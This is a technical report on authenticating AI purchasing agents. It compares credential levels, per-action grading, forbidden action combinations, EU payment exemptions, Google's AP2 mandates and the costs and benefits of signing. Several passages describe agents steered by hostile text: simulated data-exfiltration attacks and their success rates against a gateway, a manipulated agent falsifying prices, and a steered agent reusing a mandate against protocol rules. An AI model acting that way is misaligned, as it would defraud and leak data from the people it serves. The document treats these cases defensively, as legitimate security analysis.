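A supplier that requires a key in secure hardware for large orders would have to understand the evidence that every make of chip produces. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026 and not yet built, would translate that evidence into four levels. The supplier could then write a rule such as "orders above $10,000 require level AL2 and a person's approval" without naming any hardware.

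InterSAGE, a design by Zou and colleagues, ties an agent's identity card to its developer, code, operator and setting. It has three tiers of key protection. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

| Agent Authenticator level | Where the key is | Closest InterSAGE tier |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | 1: a file that other accounts can't read, for development and testing |
| AL1 | In a keystore without hardware isolation, or in a cloud workload identity system | 2: the operating system's keychain, for production |
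| AL2 | In a security chip, while the agent's own software runs unprotected | 2, if hardware backs the keychain |
| AL3 | In a protected environment that also isolates and checks the agent's code | 3: a secure enclave, for high-assurance uses |

InterSAGE assigns tiers by stage of deployment, which is a poor guide to risk. A test agent that can place real orders would keep its key in a file, while a production agent that only reads public prices would use a keychain. But Zou and colleagues also have the registry sign a list of the agent's maximum permissions, which goes on the agent's identity card. A supplier applying the riskiest-action rule could read the worst permitted action from the card and set its identity requirements to match.

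The Agent Authenticator starts from the passkeys that people use. A passkey's signature includes a flag confirming that the user was present. Ganesan replaces it with two flags, one for an action within the agent's mandate and one for an action that a person has specifically approved. For the pump order, the design would work like this:

1. The purchasing manager signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. It names the agent's key, the lowest acceptable level, the permitted suppliers and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry date.
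2. The agent asks for a quote. A separate program, the authenticator, checks the mandate and signs without disturbing anyone.
3. The agent asks to order 400 pumps. Orders are on the approval list, so the authenticator sends that action to the manager's phone and attaches the approval.
4. The supplier checks the agent's signature, the mandate, the level and the approval, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

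The software that runs the agent fills in the supplier's address from the live connection, so a steered model can't get a signature for one site and use it on another. The supplier must still check the order it receives against the action the manager approved, because the DPoP token from the last step doesn't protect the order quantity.

Building the design would probably expose other problems. For example, a slow approval could get the agent's key revoked. Each signed statement contains a counter that must always rise, and a supplier that receives a lower number treats the key as cloned and revokes it. The manager's approval covers the counter, so the authenticator has to choose the number before it contacts the phone. Suppose an order gets number 7 and the manager is at lunch. If the agent requests a quote in the meantime with number 8, the supplier will receive the approved order after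 the quote and revoke the key. The authenticator could hold back other requests until the manager answers, but then one slow approval would stop all work with that supplier.

The levels also leave out how long a key has existed. A cloud agent's key lasts for one task, while a key on a laptop lasts until its mandate expires, which could be months away. No level, including AL3, protects against steering. Ganesan relies on the mandate and the approval list for that.

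### One rare permission can raise the whole grade

An obvious objection to the riskiest-action rule is that it places excessive controls on routine work. The purchasing agent's four orders a month put it in the third class, so its 2,000 requests for quotes must meet that class's requirements too. The extra signatures add little burden, but the approvals take up the manager's time. At 30 seconds each, approving everything would take nearly 17 hours a month, while approving only the orders would take two minutes. The manager would also be too tired from approving routine requests to review an important order properly.

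The simplest response to a high-risk permission is to remove it. An agent doing routine maintenance rarely needs to delete backups, and withholding that permission would have protected PocketOS better than any credential. Removing a permission also justifies a lower grade, since a thief can't use authority that the agent doesn't have.

If the work does require the dangerous action, the operator can split the agent in two, with one agent collecting quotes under a light credential and another placing orders under a heavy one. Each needs its own key and preferably its own machine, because malware that can read both keys defeats the split. The messages between the agents matter as much. If the quote agent forwards a supplier's message in full, any hostile text in it reaches the ordering agent. A fixed form with fields for supplier, quantity and price is much safer, though a manipulated quote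 agent could still fill in a false price.

The operator can also keep one agent and demand more proof only for the dangerous action, as Ganesan's approval list does. The supplier must then reject any order backed only by the routine token, because a thief with the token would bypass the manufacturer's software. The list must also be complete, because attacks can use actions that aren't on it, as in the simulation by Kodathala and colleagues.

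These replies improve the rule by grading credentials instead of agents. An operator should grade each credential by the worst action it allows without further proof. An agent with two credentials has two grades, and only the four orders need the higher one. Key storage is harder to adjust for each action, because an operator can't move a key into hardware just before an order. If the same key signs both quotes and orders, its storage should be secure enough for orders.

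### Harmless actions that combine into harm

The rule can also grade an agent too low. The purchasing agent may read the budget and write to suppliers. Each permission looks harmless alone, but an agent with both could reveal to a supplier that the manufacturer would pay $40,000. If the supplier then raises its quote from $36,000 to $39,900, the manufacturer loses $3,900 without any unauthorized action.

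Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, addresses this with a list of forbidden combinations of actions. A gateway outside the model records the types of action the agent has taken in a session. Once the agent has read confidential data, for example, the gateway blocks it from sending anything outside. The list also includes longer forbidden sequences, which catch an agent that copies the data into a new document and then shares the copy. Each of the six test settings needed three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences.

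In 544 simulated attempts to steal data, every attack succeeded without the gateway and none succeeded when the gateway had a complete list. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded, so the protection depends on someone having thought of the right combinations. It also does less against single harmful actions within the agent's permissions. Of 510 such attacks, 60.4% still worked, because stopping them would require checking details such as the recipient or amount.

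In a harder test, Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's action into 609 runs, right after the agent's first legitimate step. No attempt to send data out succeeded with the protection on, compared with 75% to 100% without it. Eighteen other attacks succeeded. In 14, the harmful action was the same type as the task the user had requested, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files after reading them, and the list did not include that pair of actions.

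The gateway lowered the agents' task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. This loss is serious for a purchasing agent, whose job is to read internal stock levels and then write to outsiders. The operator could permit writing to outsiders after reading stock levels and forbid it after reading budgets, but only if the gateway distinguishes the two kinds of data.

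An attacker can also spread the steps over time. The gateway's memory covers one session, so an agent could save the budget figure in its notes during one session and send it in a later one. Muruaga lists this as a known limit. Using separate agents to read budgets and write to suppliers would remove most of this risk, provided they don't share notes.

A simpler way to combine actions is to repeat one. Orders of $900 each stay below the $1,000 limit for a reversible change, but 40 of them cost $36,000. Muruaga's design can cap the total number of irreversible effects in a session. An operator should grade a permission by the largest amount the agent could spend before somebody would notice. If the accounts department checks orders weekly and the agent can place at least 40 small orders a week, its permission to place them belongs in the third class.

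To cover these cases, the operator should amend the riskiest-action rule and grade each credential by the worst *result* that its permissions could produce, whether used alone, together or repeatedly. The operator can leave out a combination that a gateway reliably blocks, just as it would leave out a permission that the agent doesn't have.

### From risk class to credential

The table below matches an action's risk and the trust boundary it crosses to a particular credential, which none of the published schemes does. It combines the evidence on theft, boundaries, hardware and rotation, but it is not a standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Each cell gives the lightest reasonable arrangement, where the agent keeps its key or token, and how often to replace it.

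| Risk class | Processes on one machine | Services of one operator | Organizations with a contract | Strangers on the open web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Short-lived token; in memory; hourly | Workload credential; in software; every few hours | Short-lived token; in memory; hourly | No proof, or a signed request that names the bot; in software; every few months |
| Reversible change | Short-lived token; in memory; hourly | Workload credential; in software; every few hours | Key-bound token; in software; daily | Signature on each action; in software; daily |
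| Costly to reverse | Workload credential; in a keystore the agent can't read; every few hours | Workload credential, with signatures if a gateway decrypts requests; in software; every few hours | Signature on each action; in software; every few hours | Signature on each action, and payment in advance or a trust anchor; in hardware; yearly |
| Irreversible or severe | Signature with a person's approval; in hardware; yearly | Signature with a person's approval; in hardware; yearly | Signature with a person's approval; in hardware; yearly | Refuse until the parties have a contract or a trust anchor |

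The intervals assume automatic rotation, except for hardware keys, which gain little from frequent rotation but need replacing immediately after an intrusion. The bottom right cell is a refusal because a supplier can't work out whom to sue from an unknown key, even if the signature is valid.

The measures in the third row don't protect an order against steering, so an operator should also set the order's details in advance or have a person approve it.

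When a service offers little choice of identity method, an operator can use the table in reverse, starting with the method the service accepts and finding which actions it allows. If a supplier accepts only short-lived bearer tokens, the purchasing agent should collect quotes there and leave the ordering to a person. If the supplier accepts key-bound tokens, the agent could also reserve pumps with free cancellation, as long as someone at the manufacturer checks the reservations before they become orders.

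## What do payment rules show about matching proof to risk?

Nobody has tested the table above, but payment companies in Europe have matched proof to risk for years, and they must report how much fraud gets through. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, requires strong proof of identity for most electronic payments. It also lists the cases where a payment provider, such as a bank or card issuer, may skip that proof.

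*Strong customer authentication* combines at least two kinds of evidence: something the payer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). Together they produce a code that the provider accepts only once. For a remote payment, such as one made online, the code must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, a rule known as *dynamic linking*. The payer must see both details, and changing either makes the code invalid. One code can approve a batch of payments, but it is then tied to their total and the payees the payer agreed to. Kodathala and colleagues use dynamic linking as their model for approving agents' other actions.

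Dynamic linking doesn't cover the goods being bought. If a buyer approves a $36,000 payment to a pump supplier, the authentication code remains valid whether the order is for 400 pumps or 40.

The exemptions depend on what the payer is doing and how much money is at stake:

| Action | When the provider may skip strong authentication |
|---|---|
| Viewing a balance or the last 90 days of payments | For 180 days after the payer last used strong authentication to view them |
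| Contactless payment in a shop | Up to €50 each, with a running limit of €150 or five payments |
| Low-value remote payment | Up to €30 each, with a running limit of €100 or five payments |
| Payment to someone on the payer's trusted list | Any amount |
| Series of payments with the same amount and payee | After the first payment |
| Company payment through a dedicated business system | If the authorities accept that the system is at least as secure |
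| Remote payment that the provider judges low-risk | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |

Adding a payee to the trusted list always requires strong authentication, even though no money moves then. This is consistent with grading a permission by the worst result it could allow, because a thief who can edit the list can pay themselves later. The exemption for business systems may be the most relevant to a manufacturer's purchasing agent, since it doesn't require a person to approve each payment.

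### How running limits stop splitting

Remote payments up to €30 need no strong authentication, so without a running limit, a thief could take €3,000 from a stolen card by making 100 payments of €30.

The regulation lets the provider count either the money spent or the number of payments made since the payer last used strong authentication. If it counts money, the fourth payment goes through because the previous three total only €90, but the fifth doesn't because the previous four total €120. If it counts payments, the sixth goes through and the seventh doesn't, so the thief gets €180.

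Let *m* be the limit for one payment, *R* the limit on the running total and *N* the limit on the number of previous payments. A thief can take at most *R* + *m*, or €130, under the first method and (*N* + 1)·*m*, or €180, under the second.

The same method works for the purchasing agent that could place 40 orders of $900 each without approval. With a running limit of $3,000, the first four orders would go through and the fifth would need the manager's approval. The manufacturer would have $3,600 at risk before anyone checked the orders, instead of $36,000.

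However, approving the fifth order resets the count. A manager who sees only a routine request for $900 might approve it and give a steered agent another $3,000 to spend, so the request should also list the earlier orders. Card payments have a similar weakness, because each time the real cardholder uses strong authentication, a thief with the card details gets a new allowance.

A card issuer can keep this count because it sees every payment. Five suppliers would each see only their own orders, so the manufacturer has to keep the count itself.

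### An allowance that depends on measured fraud

Providers with little fraud can skip strong authentication for larger payments:

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate allowed for remote card payments | Highest fraud rate allowed for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A card issuer with a fraud rate of 0.05% could exempt payments up to €250. If fraud were equally common at every amount, the expected fraud loss at the highest rate permitted for each amount would be 13 cents on a €100 card payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment.

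The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments over 90 days divided by the value of all remote payments of that type. It covers both strongly authenticated and exempt payments, so a provider that exempts too many risky payments raises its own rate. If the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for that range of amounts. It can resume after one quarter within the limit.

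Besides keeping its fraud rate low, the provider must check each payment as it happens for signs such as unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location, and have the system audited at least once a year.

### Fraud with and without strong authentication

According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), card payments within the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024 had twice the fraud rate by value without strong authentication as with it. When the merchant's payment provider was outside the EEA, the rate was three times as high without it. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports a similar gap in Cyprus in the first half of 2025, with card fraud rates of 0.037% without strong authentication and 0.011% with it.

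Among credit transfers, by contrast, the fraud rate was higher for those with strong authentication. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of payment involved. Providers usually require strong authentication for larger or riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers are between a customer's own accounts or go through secure business systems.

A made-up example shows how this can happen:

| Type of payment | Fraud rate without strong authentication | Fraud rate with it | What the provider does |
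|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.01% | 0.005% | Skips it |
| High-risk | 0.10% | 0.02% | Requires it |

Strong authentication would halve fraud in the first group and cut it by 80% in the second. But the published fraud rates would be 0.02% with it and 0.01% without it, making it look as if authentication had doubled fraud.

The card figures don't cleanly measure the effect of strong authentication either. Payments without it had twice the fraud rate of payments with it, which would suggest that it helps if providers had exempted only the safest payments. But the payments without it also include many that no provider selected for low risk, such as charges that a merchant starts under an earlier permission. The figures therefore don't show how much fraud would fall if providers required strong authentication for every payment.

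Fraud rates also vary widely among the reasons for skipping it. These are for remote card payments in the second half of 2024:

| Reason for skipping strong authentication | Fraud rate by value |
|---|---|
| Trusted payee | 0.02% |
| Secure business system | 0.02% |
| Provider judged the payment low-risk | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Merchant started the payment under an earlier permission | 0.12% |
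| Recurring payment | 0.13% |

Payments under the low-value exemption had a higher fraud rate per euro spent than the 0.091% average for all remote card payments in 2024, though the exemption's limits kept each loss small. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may target payments that fall under common exemptions.

Strong authentication also does little when a thief deceives the payer. In 2024, payer manipulation accounted for 74% of credit transfer fraud by value, up from 65% a year earlier. A deceived payer can read the amount and payee correctly and still approve the payment, much as a manager might approve an order that a manipulated agent has made look reasonable. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud, compared with 38% for card fraud.

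### What the new payment regulation changes

The EU is about to replace the law behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to vote on the regulation on 14 December 2026, and that most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force.

The new regulation keeps strong authentication, clarifies the exemptions and lets providers delegate authentication to other companies, according to Zammit and Savona of the law firm WH Partners. It leaves the detailed standards to the EBA. The consulting firm PwC (2026) expects most of the new standards 12 to 18 months after the regulation enters into force. The amounts in the tables above still apply, but the EBA could change them.

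The larger change is that a payment provider will have to refund a consumer in full if a fraudster impersonates that consumer's own provider, as long as the consumer promptly reports the fraud to the provider and the police. The Paypers notes that this right doesn't cover investment or romance scams. A provider that refuses a refund on the grounds of gross negligence will have to prove that the consumer was grossly negligent, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). Card schemes and technical companies will also be liable for some failures in strong authentication, according to the law firm Freshfields. This could matter to a company that authenticates buyers on behalf of banks when an agent makes the purchase.

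### One purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let a merchant check that an agent's purchase matches what the buyer approved. In AP2, an *open mandate* sets limits for a later purchase, while a *closed mandate* approves one exact purchase.

Suppose the purchasing manager is present when the agent buys the pumps. Based on AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

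1. The agent fills a cart, and the supplier signs a *checkout* listing 400 pumps for $36,000.
2. The agent chooses a payment method from the *credential provider*, the company that supplies the manufacturer's payment details.
3. The agent drafts a *checkout mandate* for the goods and a *payment mandate* for the money. Both include a hash of the supplier's signed checkout, which links them.
4. A *trusted surface*, a screen controlled by ordinary code and not a language model, displays the mandates. The manager approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both with the manager's key.
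5. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The supplier compares the checkout mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor verifies the payment mandate and its link to the checkout.
7. The processor and the supplier return signed receipts.

If the manager won't be present, they sign open mandates in advance, perhaps allowing up to 400 pumps for at most $40,000. These contain the agent's public key, so someone who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates itself. The supplier and the credential provider then check the purchase against the manager's limits. Either can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the exact purchase.

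| Document | Who signs if the buyer is present | Who signs if the buyer is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout with goods and price | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Nobody; none are needed | Buyer, in advance |
| Closed mandates | Buyer | Agent |
| Payment receipt | Merchant's payment processor | Merchant's payment processor |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Merchant |

When the buyer is present, AP2 goes further than dynamic linking because the buyer's signature also covers the goods. If the supplier delivers only 40 pumps, the manager can show the supplier's signed offer of 400.

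However, the buyer's signature may be weaker evidence than it seems, because AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key instead of the buyer's. An arbitrator would then have the company's word that the manager approved the order, but not the manager's signature.

An agent might also use the same open mandate twice. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a steered agent might ignore the rule. Two suppliers could then each receive an order for $36,000 and find it within the $40,000 limit. The credential provider is better placed to stop the second purchase, if it records which mandates it has seen.

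Purchases made while the buyer is absent may also be hard to fit into European law. Dynamic linking requires the payer to agree to a specific amount and payee, but an open mandate may set only limits. Such a purchase would probably need an exemption, or need to be treated like a payment that a merchant starts with the payer's earlier permission. The payer uses strong authentication for those payments only once, when granting the permission. Those payments have a fraud rate of 0.12%, which is a reason for caution, though the rate for agents' purchases may differ.

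AP2 is at version 0.2. The first version focused on card-type payments with the buyer present. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared format for online shopping, includes AP2 mandates as an optional extension that works only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support it. The launch support and the extension show interest in AP2, but they don't show how many purchases agents make with it.

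Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, has a narrower purpose. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison of payment protocols, it focuses on proving that an agent is genuine, using the same HTTP signature standard as the earlier pump order. That wouldn't stop a steered agent from ordering 4,000 pumps, whereas under AP2 the supplier could refuse the order because it exceeded the manager's limits. A supplier could use Visa's protocol to decide which agents may enter its shop and AP2 to decide which orders to accept.

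Neither kind of signature settles who pays if a purchase goes wrong. AP2's documentation says that existing payment systems leave liability unclear when an agent buys something, and AP2 provides evidence for a dispute but no procedure for resolving it. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that the American Arbitration Association and several companies are introducing a Legal Context Protocol to fill this gap. The protocol would let agents find and verify a deal's terms, its governing law and how to resolve disputes.

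### What carries over to other agent actions

Payments are unusually easy to grade because they have a price, and because somebody can often refund the money. Other actions may have neither.

| | Card payment | Pump order | Deleted database | Leaked file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the operator know the possible loss in advance? | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Can someone undo it? | Often, with a refund | Partly, with a return | Only from a backup | No |
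| Who bears the loss? | The law assigns it | The contract can assign it | Often unclear | Often unclear |

Running limits can carry over from payments to other actions if the operator counts something other than money. For example, an agent might be allowed to delete up to 20 files before a person has to approve more. But one of those files could be the only copy of a contract, while a €30 payment can't cost more than €30. Counting works best when the items are similar and replaceable, such as temporary files or draft orders.

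The allowance based on measured fraud is harder to copy, because one agent rarely takes enough risky actions to produce a reliable rate. The purchasing agent places 12 orders a quarter. Even if 22% of its orders were bad, it would still have about a 5% chance of placing no bad orders in a quarter. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of its orders were bad, it would need about 30,000 good orders in a row, which would take more than 600 years. A company that runs thousands of similar agents could combine their records, but only for failures that somebody notices. Cardholders can spot false charges on their statements, but nobody may notice a leaked file.

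The payment rules also give providers a reason to use exemptions carefully, because a provider that skips strong authentication is liable if the payment was unauthorized. By contrast, a software company that lets its agent delete files without asking may lose nothing if the agent deletes a customer's database. Companies can write a similar rule into their contracts. A supplier might accept unsigned orders up to $1,000 and agree to bear the loss if one is false.

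A backup that the agent can't reach is the nearest thing to a refund for deleted data, and PocketOS lacked one. An operator could also make the storage system hold deleted files for a week, which would make deletion reversible and justify lighter proof. No similar delay helps once a confidential file has left the company, so an operator shouldn't exempt even small transfers of confidential data from strong proof.

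## How can the benefit and cost of signing be compared in numbers?

A European payment provider can base its exemptions on a fraud rate that it measures every quarter. An agent's operator rarely has such a rate, but can still estimate what a signature saves and what it costs. Signing an action is worthwhile when:

*p*·*L* > *c* + *f*·*D*

Here *p* is the chance per action of a loss that signing would prevent, and *L* is the size of that loss. On the cost side, *c* is the cost of making, checking and storing the signature, *f* is the chance that signing blocks a valid action, and *D* is the cost of one such block.

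Researchers use the same comparison for other safeguards. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to reviewing an AI system's answers. If an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) study insurance for agents' mistakes and recommend intervening exactly when the expected loss avoided is at least the added cost. For signatures, listing *f*·*D* separately helps because blocked work can cost more than the signatures.

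Suppose, with invented figures, that a signature costs $0.000001, signing blocks one valid action in 100,000, each block costs $2, and signing prevents a loss once in 10 million actions. The break-even loss is:

*L* = (*c* + *f*·*D*)/*p* = (0.000001 + 0.00001 × 2)/0.0000001 = $210

In this example, signing is worth its cost for any action that could lose more than $210. Failures cost twenty times as much as computing the signatures, so halving failures would lower the break-even loss by $100, while halving the computing cost would lower it by $5.

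When twenty agents shared one TPM chip in Sambrook and Sovio's test, 67 of 100 signing requests failed. With *f* = 0.67 and the other figures unchanged, the break-even loss is about $13.4 million. The same chip completed every request when one or five agents used it, so whether signing is worthwhile can depend on how many agents share a device.

The operator must also add the fixed yearly cost of running the key system, divided by the number of actions. One day of staff time a month at $100 an hour comes to $9,600 a year:

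| Actions per year | Fixed cost per action | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.0096 | $96,210 |
| 10 million | $0.00096 | $9,810 |
| 100 million | $0.000096 | $1,170 |
| 1 billion | $0.0000096 | $306 |

In the first row, signing costs $9,621 a year and prevents one loss every ten years, so it is worth its cost only if that loss exceeds $96,210. Most companies' agents are probably closer to the top of this table than the bottom, which makes staff time a larger concern than computing or blocked work.

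### Which losses signing prevents

*p* is easy to overestimate, because signing should be credited only with preventing losses that the next cheaper arrangement would let through. If the manufacturer replaces a shared API key with signatures and thefts stop, a key-bound token would probably have stopped most of them with less trouble. Signing adds protection mainly against requests altered at a gateway or in a queue, and against false requests that arrive over a connection many agents share.

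Signing also does not protect against steering. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that signatures, logs and monitoring cannot prove in advance that an action will be correct, safe or compliant. Suppose one action in a million causes a loss, and hostile text or the model's own mistakes cause nine in ten of those losses. Signing can then prevent at most one loss in 10 million actions. In the first example, an operator who used one in a million for *p* would calculate a break-even loss of $21 instead of the correct $210.

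The same paper proposes that selected actions carry a cryptographic certificate showing that they meet a formal specification. This could prevent some of the other losses, but someone has to write the specification, which is easier for "pay only invoices that match a delivery" than for "make a sensible change to the code."

A signature that settles a dispute moves a loss from one company to another. The supplier can count the money it would recover as part of *L*, but an owner of both companies would gain nothing from the transfer. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction in insurance. In their experiments, accurate premiums left the worst losses unchanged, and those losses fell only with intervention before a harmful action.

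*L* should include all the losses that occur before someone notices the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, K and D, 2026) compares a clerk who misreads a page and places one bad order with an agent that repeats the mistake in every order the page influences. If a faulty gateway corrupts forty orders of $900 each before anyone checks, the loss from that incident is $36,000.

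### Three agents at one manufacturer

Suppose the manufacturer has one agent that searches internal documents, one that merges and releases the software for its pumps, and one that pays suppliers. All three already authenticate each session with a workload credential and mutual TLS. The manufacturer could leave them as they are, have them sign only risky or boundary-crossing actions, or have them sign every action.

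The inputs below are invented, except for the $130,000 loss on a payment. That is roughly the average loss from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager to divert a payment. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about this fraud in 2024, with losses of close to $2.8 billion, according to Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025).

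| | Search agent | Code agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine actions per year | 9,990,000 ordinary searches | 199,000 edits and tests | 38,000 invoice checks |
| Risky actions per year | 10,000 searches of personnel files | 1,000 merges and releases | 12,000 payments |
| *p* and *L*, routine | 1 in 1 billion; $500 | 1 in 100 million; $10,000 | 1 in 100 million; $1,000 |
| *p* and *L*, risky | 1 in 10 million; $50,000 | 1 in 100,000; $2 million | 1 in 100,000; $130,000 |
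| *D*, routine | $0.10 | $5 | $5 |
| *D*, risky | $0.10 | $500 | $50 |

As before, each signature costs $0.000001, signing blocks one valid action in 100,000, and the key system takes $9,600 of staff time a year. The next table adds the remaining preventable losses to the cost of signing.

| Expected cost per year | Search agent | Code agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session authentication only | $55 | $20,020 | $15,600 |
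| Signing only risky actions | $9,605 | $9,625 | $9,606 |
| Signing everything | $9,620 | $9,615 | $9,608 |

For the code agent, session authentication leaves an expected loss of $20,000 a year from releases (1,000 × 1/100,000 × $2 million) and $20 from routine work. Signing the releases removes the $20,000 loss but costs $9,600 for the key system and $5 for blocked releases.

The search agent should keep its session authentication, because signing would cost over a hundred times what it could save. Signing is worth its cost for the other two agents, but signing every action instead of only some changes their costs by only $10 and $2 a year. Because the inputs are guesses, those differences are too small to show which option is better.

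If one key system could serve all three agents for $9,600, signing their risky actions would cost $9,636 a year in total, compared with $35,675 for session authentication alone. Signing searches of personnel files would then save $50 a year and cost two cents, but it would be worthwhile only if connecting the search agent to the key system took less than half an hour of staff time a year.

The manufacturer should work out each agent's figures separately. In a simulated insurance portfolio, Xu and colleagues found that charging all customers of a product the same premium made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000.

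Their scoring method wouldn't suit the search agent, however. It multiplies each action's risk by how irreversible the action is and treats reading as harmless, so it would give a leaked personnel file no weight.

### Which inputs change the answer

The next table shows how far each input can move, with the others fixed, before signing the risky actions stops paying.

| Input | Starting value | Limit for code agent | Limit for payment agent |
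|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 in 100,000 | At least 1 in 208,000 | At least 1 in 162,000 |
| *f* | 0.001% | At most 2.1% | At most 1.0% |
| *c* | $0.000001 | At most $10.40 | At most $0.50 |
| Fixed yearly cost | $9,600 | At most $19,995 | At most $15,594 |

The price of a signature could rise by a factor of several hundred thousand without changing either decision. The chance of a preventable loss, *p*, matters far more. If *p* were half the assumed value, signing would cost more than it saved for the payment agent and save only slightly more than it cost for the code agent. If the manufacturer shared the key system, *p* could be 3.7 times lower for both agents before signing cost more than it saved.

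Requiring a person's approval as well adds far more to the cost of each action than signing does. At 30 seconds each, approvals cost about $0.83 per payment, or $10,000 a year. The cost per payment is above the payment agent's limit of $0.50, so approvals are worthwhile only if they catch enough bad payments that a signature would let through. Preventing one extra $130,000 loss every 13 years would cover their cost.

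Being selective saves much more when each check is expensive. Xu and colleagues tested this on records of 1,000 coding tasks. To reduce the worst losses by the same amount, a policy that intervened only when the expected savings exceeded the cost needed to review 18.8% of the tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers needed to review 51.3%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and having people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, unfamiliar or uncertain. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and planting deliberate errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

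Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for how many actions to leave unreviewed. If *r* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread from one unreviewed action to others, the best unreviewed share is:

*a* = (*r* − *h*)/(2β*h*)

With β = 1.5 and harm at 30% of the cost of a review, the operator should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If harm rises to 80% of the cost, the unreviewed share falls to 8%, and if harm exceeds the cost, a person should review every action. Without β, which accounts for how errors spread, the formula would leave every action unreviewed whenever harm was below the cost of a review, so an operator who ignores that spread will review too little.

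Expected costs can also understate the harm from rare disasters. A $2 million loss once a century averages $20,000 a year, but a small manufacturer might not survive it. Such a company could reasonably pay more than $20,000 a year to avoid the risk. Insurers make a similar adjustment, and the premium Xu and colleagues propose adds a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

The Gordon-Loeb model, a standard way to set security budgets, suggests a tighter limit. In this model, the best budget maximizes the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that, under the two common assumptions about how spending reduces risk, the best budget is never above about 37% of the expected loss. The code agent's limit would be about $7,400 a year, less than the key system's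 $9,600 cost. The limit for all three agents together would be about $13,100, which covers the system.

Signing would still save the code agent more than it costs, even if the agent had to pay for the system alone. The model's limit doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that an operator can buy any amount of protection, whereas a key system comes as a whole. But exceeding the limit is a good reason to look for a cheaper way to get most of the benefit, such as a rented signing service that needs less staff time.

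### Arguments for signing everything

Once the key system is running, signing every action in the example costs little more than signing only the risky ones. Rajagopalan and Rao's software signs and checks an action in about a fifth of a millisecond. In their design, whenever a request crosses a boundary, the receiver rejects it unless it carries valid proof. If the agent signs only risky actions, the receiver has to decide whether to accept each unsigned request, and an attacker can try to make a risky request look routine.

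The operator's risk grades may also be wrong. Suppose the code agent's operator has graded some actions as routine that are as dangerous as releases. Signing would save an average of $20 on each of those actions, while an unnecessary signature costs $0.000051. Signing all routine actions would therefore pay for itself even if only one in 392,000 were misgraded.

Attackers can also look for the actions that the operator left unsigned. If the manufacturer signs payments but not changes to suppliers' bank details, a thief could alter a supplier's account number and wait for the agent to sign the next payment. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that following the Gordon-Loeb model often leads to too little spending because the model leaves out attackers who respond to defenses. When the attacker is rational, a defender may do best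 to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The break-even rule has the same weakness if the operator treats *p* as fixed.

A complete record also helps after an incident. Arbel and colleagues describe investigators using signatures to trace an unauthorized action back through a chain of delegation to the company and person responsible. An unsigned step would leave a gap in that chain. Ganesan's proposed authenticator would record every request it signs or refuses. Each signed request would include a hash of the record so far, so outside services could help expose a deleted entry.

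### Arguments against signing everything

If an agent signs everything, a failure in the key system can stop all its work. A failure rate of one in 100,000 allows only about five minutes of downtime a year if the agent works around the clock. Four hours of downtime would raise the failure rate, *f*, to about 0.00046. Blocked edits and tests would then cost the code agent's operator about $450 a year, while signing them saves only $20. Signing releases would still pay, because it prevents $20,000 in losses and blocked releases would cost about $230.

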